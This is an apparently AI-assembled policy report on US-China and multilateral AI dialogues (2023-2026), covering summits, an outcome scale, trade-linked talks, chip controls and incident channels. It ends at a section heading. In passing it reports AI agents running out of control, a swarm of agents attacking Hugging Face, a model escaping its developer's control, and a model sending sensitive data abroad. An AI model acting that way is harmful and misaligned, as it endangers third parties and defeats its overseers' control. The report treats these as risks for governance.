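# International AI dialogues and the part played by European host cities

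## What counts as an AI dialogue and what it can produce

International AI dialogues are meetings in which governments, or people close to governments, talk with counterparts abroad about the risks, uses and rules of artificial intelligence. Some are closed sessions between two delegations of officials. Others are summits of national leaders, conferences at the United Nations, or seminars where former officials and academics discuss ideas that a serving diplomat could not easily propose. The best-known series began in 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted later summits, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Geneva will follow. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and The Hague hosted an early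 summit on military AI in 2023.

People disagree widely about the value of these meetings. The disagreement is hard to settle while words such as "talks", "agreement" and "deal" can refer to anything from a morning of prepared remarks to a ratified treaty, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Dialogues and neighbouring forums

A dialogue is an exchange of views in which nobody has committed to producing an agreed text, so it may serve its purpose even if nothing is put in writing. In a negotiation, delegates have a mandate to agree on wording and trade concessions over it, and the negotiation fails if they produce no text. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, ran such a negotiation for its convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024.

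"Summit" refers to the rank of the participants. A meeting of leaders may include a dialogue, conclude a negotiation, or achieve little. A standards committee writes technical specifications through a fixed procedure of drafts, comments and votes. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly run one for AI. A treaty creates a treaty body to monitor how the parties carry out what they signed.

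In practice, the forms of dialogue overlap. US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Combining the subjects leaves outsiders unsure whether either side made a concession on one in exchange for wording on the other.

### Who sits at the table

Diplomats also sort talks into tracks. Track 1 means officials speaking for their governments. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, notes that this is how most people picture diplomacy. Track 2 means talks among private experts only, many of them former officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. Track 1.5 mixes the two, so officials may attend in a private capacity, or private experts may come with something close to instructions from their government.

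AI dialogues have taken place on all three tracks. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 was Track 1. In the same week, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand for a Track 2 exchange, which DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes as the deeper of the two. The China-US dialogue held in Beijing in August 2026 was Track 1.5 and covered AI among other topics. A dialogue can be called Track 1.5 even when official participation is uneven. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) mentions government agencies on the Chinese side, but the only American participant it names is the Asia Society, a private body.

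Track 2 appeals to governments because it is deniable. In *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the former US official David Edelman explains that private experts can look for places where two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can then take up some of the ideas or reject them all. Edelman has spent seven years in a Track 2 series that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The series began in October 2019, according to Xu's *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025). The drawback of deniability is that the experts cannot commit anybody. In October 2025, a Track 2 meeting on the digital economy in Beijing ended with a paper from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, one of the two conveners. The paper is titled *Consensus Agreement* (2025), but its recommendations bind neither government.

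AI dialogues can also be divided by the number of states involved. Bilateral talks are between two governments, like the AI dialogue that China and Australia agreed to set up in November 2026. Plurilateral forums admit a chosen group of states. The clearest case is the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that drew up a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, since neither China nor Russia belongs to it. Multilateral forums are open to all or nearly all states. The main one for AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025.

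AI dialogues may or may not include companies. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental", in UN usage, generally means that companies and civil society groups do not take part. He finds that awkward for AI because private firms and universities invented the technology and no state has a monopoly on it. A purely intergovernmental forum can agree on a test for advanced models without anyone present who has built such a model.

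### Why governments say they talk

Governments say they hold these meetings to learn what the other side fears and intends, reduce accidents, agree on rules, and make products and tests compatible.

The declared aim of the Geneva meeting was learning. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), published the day before, said the two governments would discuss how each understands and tries to address the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese notice, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last phrase left room for China to raise US export controls, which it did.

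By 2026, accidents had become a higher priority in these dialogues. The term here covers a military crisis that neither side wanted, a model that escapes its developer's control, and a model that reaches terrorists or criminals. After the US and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September the two governments agreed to open an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack.

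China and the United States prefer different forums for setting AI rules. In Geneva, China told the Americans that the United Nations should lead and that it hoped for a widely accepted global framework. US officials were putting most of their effort into the G7 at the time, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, describes a more basic obstacle in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"). It argues that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a "major risk", since no joint rule can rest on a term that each defines differently.

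Compatibility is mostly a goal for allies. When Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, spoke in 2024 of working together on everything from norms to technical standards, he meant with partners who share American values. Rivals aim only to cooperate on testing. Ahead of the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's view that the new dialogue would involve sharing testing methods. Shared methods matter because two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model if their methods differ, and then neither government can rely on the other's results.

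Governments also have reasons beyond the ones they publish. China-US Focus reports that the Chinese delegation in Geneva also sought to reverse US limits on technology transfer, and it interprets China's support for the UN partly as an appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms.

### The outcome scale

Dialogues produce such different kinds of results that comparing them requires a scale. The scale in this report has seven steps, and a dialogue's rating is the highest step for which there is evidence.

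| Step | What has to exist | Where an outsider can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meeting held | The parties met | Official notices, press reports |
| 2. Separate readouts | Each party published its own account | The accounts |
| 3. Joint statement | One text that all parties accept | The text and its list of supporters |
| 4. Standing body or channel | A forum or line with named people and a duty to meet or answer | Mandate, chairs, dates, contact points |
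| 5. Voluntary commitments with reporting | Public promises, plus regular reports on how each party keeps them | The reports |
| 6. Binding treaty | A text in force that creates legal duties | Signatures and ratifications |
| 7. Conduct changed | A party acts differently because of the talks | Only through a comparison |

A readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other side has not agreed to. Two readouts can be very similar without amounting to a joint statement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the official texts of September 2026 side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". The sentences otherwise match almost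 word for word, which suggests that officials had settled the wording together and then agreed to use different names.

Readouts of the same talks can also differ. Bessent said on American television in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"). This understanding is at step 2 on the scale, despite the importance of its subject.

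A joint statement publicly commits its supporters to the same words. The standard example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed. Such texts usually contain non-binding commitments, which no court or treaty body can enforce. These commitments stay at step 3 if nobody has to report on them. Reporting moves them to step 5, because readers can then compare what was promised with what was done. The G7's code of conduct reached step 5 in 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, opened a scheme through which AI companies publish how they apply the code. A treaty goes further, because states that ratify it accept legal duties.

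Step 4 should be read strictly, because announcing a body is easy. China and Australia announced their dialogue in a joint statement, as UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* ("Mainland China and Australia set up an AI dialogue mechanism") reports, so they stay at step 3 until the dialogue meets. The US-China dialogue has a better claim to step 4. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") reports that the two sides, headed by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, held a first round in September 2026 and will hold the next on 27 November. The incident channel is further behind. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the two governments still had to decide which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen to a party that does not report.

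The steps are ordered by how hard each result is to obtain and to abandon, not by its value. A treaty that only requires its parties to do what they already do may be less valuable than an unrecorded conversation in which someone talks a general out of a bad idea.

### Why the last step is different

Steps 1 to 6 leave records, such as a notice, a text or a list of ratifications. Changed conduct leaves evidence too, but that evidence does not show what caused the change. The effect of the talks is the difference between what a government does after them and what it would have done without them, which nobody can observe.

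The understanding on military AI shows how hard it is to tell whether a promise has had any effect. If neither the United States nor China launches a major operation without human involvement in the next five years, the promise may have restrained both armies, or neither may ever have planned to hand such a decision to a machine.

Comparing conduct before and after a meeting does not solve the problem, since governments choose when to meet. They may meet because both have already decided on restraint, and the talks will then get credit for that earlier decision. Or they may meet because relations have become dangerous, and a useful meeting can then look like a failure if a bad year follows. Better evidence can come from a similar state that stayed outside the forum, from plans or budgets that a government drew up beforehand and then dropped, or from internal papers that tie a decision to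 something the other side said. All of these are rare for AI, where most of the talks are recent and closed, so claims at step 7 deserve more suspicion than claims at any other step.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024 on the scale

The meeting certainly took place, as both governments named the date, the city and the lead officials. They published separate accounts of it, as Keaten and Chan (2024) note in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. The White House's second *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), from the day after the meeting, called the discussion "candid and constructive" and recorded American concern over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry's version, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, does not mention misuse. It records a "stern stance" on US restrictions, which the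 American text omits. Beyond the basic details, the accounts share little except that the two sides explained their approaches to AI risk and that the meeting stemmed from the summit between Biden and Xi in November 2023.

The Geneva meeting stands at step 2. It produced no joint statement or concrete decisions, as China-US Focus reported a month later. The Chinese side had billed it as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies a series, and the Americans affirmed the need for open lines of communication, but it does not reach step 4 because no second round followed under Biden. Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, calls the attempt "shambolic" and says the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

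### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen between May and November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

| Date | Place | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Paris | OECD members and six other governments |
| February 2023 | The Hague | Netherlands and South Korea as hosts, other governments |
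| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom as host, 27 other countries, the European Union, AI companies |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | United States and China |
| May 2024 | Thailand | American and Chinese private experts |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom as hosts, other governments, AI companies |
| September 2024 | Vilnius | Council of Europe states, the European Union, the United States and others |
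| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi |
| February 2025 | Paris | France and India as chairs, other governments, AI companies |
| October 2025 | Beijing | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India as host, other governments, AI companies |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi |
| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi |
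| November 2026 | Beijing | China and Australia |

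## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have held official talks on AI in two phases. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping started the first when they met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met only once during that phase. Donald Trump and Xi started the second in Beijing in May 2026, and the ministers already negotiating over tariffs soon took it over.

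### San Francisco and Geneva

The 2023 agreement committed the two governments only to talk. Six months later, on 14 May 2024, their delegations met behind closed doors in Geneva. Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese readout lists the participants. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. The American chairs were Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council. China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Officials from the US Department of Commerce, which writes the controls on chip exports, also attended.

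The choice of delegation heads suggests that the two governments had prepared for different kinds of discussion. The United States sent technology specialists, while China sent the diplomat responsible for relations with the United States, for whom AI was one of many disputes between the two countries.

The Americans complained about misuse of AI and the Chinese about US restrictions. The Chinese complaint sounds harsher in some translations than in others. Geopolitechs has "restrictions and pressure", while the official English version, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), has "restrictions and repression". The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities as well as risks, but this commits neither to any action, so the meeting remains at step 2 on the outcome scale.

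No second round followed while Biden was president, and the Chinese readout named no date for one. Ryan Hass of Brookings blames mismatched expectations. That fits the choice of chairs, but it explains a poor first meeting better than the lack of a second. The two sides' bargaining positions probably mattered more. China wanted to discuss export controls, which an acting envoy could hardly have offered to lift. It preferred to work out rules on risk, the subject the United States wanted to discuss, at the UN. By mid-November 2024 Trump had won the election and Biden's officials had about two months left in office.

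Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If they are right, the United States lost a source of information when no second round took place, even if the delegations would have agreed on nothing.

### The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons

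Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. They agreed, in Centrum.cz's paraphrase, that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. No joint document appears to record this agreement, so it also belongs at step 2. In substance it went further than anything from Geneva, because the two presidents named a specific decision they would not leave to a machine.

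The understanding covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the systems that inform it. It would still allow an AI model to sort satellite images, judge whether a radar signal is a missile and recommend a response, even if the president then had only a few minutes to approve the recommendation.

Biden and Xi also did not provide any way to check compliance. Such a check is hard to imagine because states guard the software in their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else. The promise probably required little of either government, since neither was publicly planning to automate a launch. It may matter most later, if an official in either government proposes such a plan and has to argue against a position that the country's own leader took in front of a rival.

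### Beijing and the first round inside the trade talks

The next official round of talks on AI came 28 months after the one in Geneva. It followed from the Beijing summit of May 2026, where, according to Chow, the two governments agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. The public record of that summit includes little else about AI except Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark about a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The summit counts as step 2 at most.

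The new talks took place through trade negotiations, by then the busiest channel between the two governments, rather than returning to the foreign ministry. In 2025 the two governments had agreed on a tariff truce in South Korea, under which the United States cut tariffs and China suspended extra export controls on rare earths, as UDN's *陸前首席談判代表：中美1月貿易會談 將開啟新篇章* ("Former Chinese chief negotiator: January trade talks will open a new chapter") recounts. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the trade negotiations. The eighth round, held in the United States in September 2026, was the first to include AI.

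The Chinese commerce ministry described that round at a press conference on 24 September, according to 每经网's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce ministry: the two sides hold a first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism"). Most of the items it listed were commercial: reciprocal tariff cuts, a board of trade, a board of investment, and the extension of an arrangement from earlier talks in Kuala Lumpur. The ministry also said that He and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI "under the trade consultation mechanism", and that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. It appeared to treat the earlier Geneva talks as separate, since it called this dialogue the first.

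Bessent told the American channel CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months"). Bessent wanted the two governments to reach a shared view of the main risks, among which he named non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, and AI agents that run out of control. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by a swarm of the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and said that AI laboratories could slow their work at any time.

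This list differs from the one the Americans took to Geneva. In 2024 they accused China itself of misusing AI. In 2026 Bessent spoke mostly of dangers from companies, criminals and faulty software. Two rival governments can discuss these without either admitting fault, which makes agreement easier. But the list leaves out what each government might do to the other with AI, which is what their armed forces worry about.

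### The Washington summit and the quarrel over a name

Trump and Xi took up the ministers' work when they met in Washington between 23 and 25 September. Their meeting led to the new AI dialogue and the incident channel. The two governments' announcements differ mainly over a name and a date.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Even if Xi did accept the American term, his officials have not adopted it, and Chinese writers still use "artificial intelligence". When the financial magazine Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") two months later, the accompanying summary of the September deal used the term "China-US AI dialogue".

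The United States has also had trouble with its partners over its word for AI. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Trump administration adopted the word under an executive order in September. In November, nine partner countries signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, which needed a footnote saying that some signers call the technology "artificial intelligence".

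For now the quarrel is mostly about pride, because in American official usage the two terms mean the same thing. The choice of term could matter more in a detailed agreement, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for future systems that surpass people at nearly everything. A government that wanted to escape a duty to report accidents could argue that an ordinary model, or the targeting software in a drone, does not count as superintelligence.

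The White House gives the date of the meeting as "by November", China as "in November", and UDN as the fourth quarter of the year. A December meeting would be on time only under UDN's version.

The dialogue has arguably reached step 4, but the incident channel stays at step 2 until it works. The two governments have announced the channel in separate texts, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

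### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

AI was not the main subject of the talks in the weeks that followed. On 6 November He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The Chinese account, published by 新京报 as *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026) ("He Lifeng holds a video call with Bessent and Greer"), mentions trade and a protest at recent American restrictions, but not AI.

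Four days later, Bessent featured AI prominently in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Two weeks later, Abiri's article in Caixin proposed that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

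Bessent was less definite about what Washington would give up. According to the same report, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent's speech also placed AI among commercial achievements. He listed the two new boards for trade and investment and a framework for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' with China during APEC in Shenzhen"). The speech has no rating on the outcome scale because it is one government's forecast of a meeting.

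Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The main result for AI was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. It rests on Bessent's account and appears in no written joint statement, so it stays at step 2. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent counts it among the major achievements of Trump's trip. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Those words are compatible with Bessent's account, but they could apply equally to civilian AI.

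Trump gave some support to the idea that he and Xi had agreed on something. Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference on 20 November and told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said the rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are consistent if Trump accepts a deal between two leaders but rejects one made at the UN. He has not said what the guardrails are.

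The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one from Lima but vaguer, because "major military action" has no agreed meaning, whereas the use of a nuclear weapon is a recognisable act that very few people can order. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

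It is also odd that the news came from a finance minister, since the two armed forces held their own talks that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and another on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, which overlapped with the summit. It does not mention AI as a subject of either meeting. If officers in those groups have received no instructions about AI, the understanding has not reached the people who would have to apply it.

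Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three issued a declaration. Accounts of it disagree about AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* lists AI among the fields in which the leaders pledged closer cooperation. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, goes through the text and finds agreement on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but does not list AI. The Korea Times gives a similar list. Gulf News may have combined the text with remarks the leaders made around the same time, so the declaration is weak evidence of any three-way commitment on AI.

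### The November round and the Miami summit

Only UDN appears to have given 27 November as the date of the next round of talks on AI. Searches of the English and Chinese press up to early December found no report that the round took place, and no mention of a venue or result. The searches may have missed a notice on an official website, or the two sides may have met without publicising it.

It is also possible that the Shenzhen summit replaced the round. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, and his speech of 10 November suggested the same. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's summary still described the next dialogue as set for November. A delay would also explain the silence.

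The working group on agriculture, part of the trade side of the mechanism, held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* ("China and the US make progress in farm trade negotiations"), and the Chinese commerce ministry published an account of it. The two governments were therefore able to arrange official talks in the week after the summit and willing to make them public. If the AI round did not happen, the reason was not a general breakdown in contact.

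Trump and Xi's next chance to discuss AI is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at a Trump family golf resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). On 4 December Trump said that Xi would attend, РИА Новости's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) ("Trump announces Xi Jinping's visit to the G20 summit in Miami") reports. But according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) ("Trump says Putin declined the invitation"), he promised only that China would be represented in some form.

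Neither government appears to have announced an AI item for the Miami summit. Realitatea lists new technologies among the summit's main themes, alongside deregulation and energy security, and these could include AI. The formal agenda may not matter much, however. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites diplomatic sources who said Washington had stripped the agenda of substance and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

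### Trade negotiators in place of diplomats

The biggest change since 2024 is the seniority of the negotiators. China sent a director-general to Geneva, and the United States sent an acting envoy and a White House official. In 2026 the talks are between a Chinese vice-premier and a member of the US cabinet, each of whom can take a proposal to his president within days. The benefit was clear in September, when Bessent and He agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel at their AI session and the leaders announced both that month. Nothing comparable followed the Geneva talks in Biden's remaining eight months in office.

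The trade mechanism also provides regular meetings at which AI can be discussed. Its negotiators had met eight times by September 2026 and hold video calls in between, so a subject on their list comes up again without a special meeting. In 2024, diplomats had to arrange a separate meeting to discuss AI, and they managed to do so only once.

The known leaders of the new dialogue are a finance minister and an economic planner, whose seniority does not guarantee technical knowledge of AI. They may bring specialists, but the Chinese commerce ministry named none when it described the September session. The shared testing methods that Bessent has promised require people who know how to test a model, and an incident channel requires someone who can judge at any hour whether a report is serious.

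Tying the dialogue to the trade truce carries a further risk. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to UDN. If it collapses, the AI talks lose the framework they belong to, even if neither government has changed its mind about AI. The Geneva talks also depended on the general state of relations, but they faced no tariff deadline.

Critics of the arrangement should fear most that one side will weaken a safety measure in exchange for a concession on another subject. China could offer to make the incident channel work in return for chips. The United States could drop a demand about testing in return for farm purchases. Either deal would look normal to a trade negotiator, whose job is to exchange concessions across subjects. No public evidence shows that Bessent or He has proposed such a deal, but they negotiate in private, and outsiders would see only the result.

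Keeping trade officials out of the talks would not remove the link to trade. The Chinese delegation raised US restrictions in Geneva, even though diplomats led those talks and tariffs were not the subject. The current negotiators are more able to strike a bargain, but Bessent cannot grant access to chips by himself. The Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick handles export controls, and Trump has the final say. The Straits Times notes that Bessent and Lutnick have differed publicly over chip restrictions.

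### The chip rule of 16 November

The strongest test of the arrangement came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, when the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Tseng dates the rule's release to Sunday 15 November. Earlier controls, which began in 2022, restricted the sale of chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in a third country that had bought the same chips legally. The new rule is meant to close that route, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

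Chips and AI safety remained separate subjects on the day itself. Washington did not hold the rule back until after the summit, although it would have had good reason to if it were trading chips for progress on safety. Xi went ahead with the meeting and discussed AI, which he could have refused to do if Beijing made its cooperation on safety depend on chips. Bessent came home with the understanding on military decisions. He insisted on CNBC that the two subjects were separate, praising the curbs on remote access and saying that human control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

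The test is imperfect because the rule's timing may reflect a domestic scandal more than any judgment about Shenzhen. Gulf News reports that the rule followed allegations of chip smuggling involving Nvidia, the main American maker of AI chips. China may also have responded less visibly. Its account of the summit omitted the military limits that Bessent announced, and no record of the November round on AI has surfaced. Both facts are consistent with a quiet reprisal, but equally with ordinary caution and a crowded schedule.

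Beijing's later statements are harder to reconcile with Bessent's view that the subjects are separate. UDN reports that on 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry listed American measures that it said depart from the consensus between the two leaders. The list includes the limits on remote computing and US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain". The sanctions put Bessent in an awkward position, because he leads the talks on AI risk while his department penalises Chinese AI companies.

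China has not publicly called off the dialogue over any of this. But its officials treat the leaders' consensus as a single package, so they can count a chip rule as a breach of the same understanding that produced the AI talks. Bessent treats safety as a separate matter on which rivals can cooperate while they compete. The two governments have not settled this disagreement, so the next export control could disrupt the dialogue.

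It is also uncertain how much leverage chips give Washington. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy under licence, because it is building its own supply. An offer to sell more of them may therefore gain Washington little. Rented computing power seems to matter more. Gulf News mentions reports that the new rule has slowed work on some Chinese models, and Alibaba and Tencent have told investors that Chinese laboratories will have to rely more on domestic chips. If the laboratories manage to do so, the United States will have less to offer in any future bargain over safety.

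China has proposed its own limits on exporting Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and can be used for hacking. These limits could serve Bessent's goal of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and they would give He Lifeng something to offer in negotiations.

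## Channels for warning another government of an AI incident

An incident channel lets one government tell another, quickly and privately, that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm across the border. It needs a contact on each side who answers at any hour and a shared understanding of what to report. Trump and Xi agreed to set one up in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the single sentence each government used to describe it.

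An incident channel carries facts between officials, ideally before their leaders have to get involved, whereas leaders use a hotline to manage a crisis on any subject, usually after it has begun. Arms-control notifications, by contrast, mostly cover events a state has planned, such as a missile test, which a treaty obliges it to announce in a fixed format. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

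Public incident databases collect press reports after the event. The OECD runs one, and some of its entries do not describe emergencies. *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), for example, covers the Beijing summit, and its AI-generated summary misspells Bessent's name. FAS, an American science policy group, considers such databases better suited to public accountability than to government use.

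### From detection to reply

A warning passes through several people or organisations before it reaches another government. First, somebody must notice the incident, and this is often the developer. But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see only part of what happens. It can discover that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, without seeing what the thief does with them. The evidence may even be in a different country from the one affected. According to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Bessent cites a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American developer Anthropic. The September agreement leaves detection to companies' existing practices.

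The company must then tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. In the United States, California has a reporting law, but the federal government's reviews of models are voluntary, as Bessent said in an *Axios Show* interview reported by Brown. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in Congress, PYMNTS reports. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would impose reporting duties on developers once their training passes a set amount of computing power, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. China's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, consider reporting systems in both countries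 underdeveloped. The September agreement did not commit either government to improve its reporting system.

Next, an official has to judge whether the event is serious enough to pass on. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. The announcements that followed refer only to "incidents", which the White House did not define. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggest defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

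A named office must then send the warning, but neither government has publicly named one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some relevant assets, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for the task. China has a similar problem. Elmgren and Koh propose that the State Department run the American end, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI laboratories. They would pair the foreign ministry with the internet regulator in Beijing. They wrote before the trade negotiators took over the dialogue, so the channel may now go to Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's team.

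Finally, the receiving side has to confirm that it got the message, ask questions and say what it is doing. The September announcements neither require an answer nor set a deadline for one. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose a joint review after each incident, so that the two sides could correct the first report if it was wrong.

The leaders agreed that there should be a bilateral channel for AI incidents. About a week after the summit, Brown reported that Bessent had said on *The Axios Show* that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks in Shenzhen, but it reports no procedure for the channel.

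### Three cases against three thresholds

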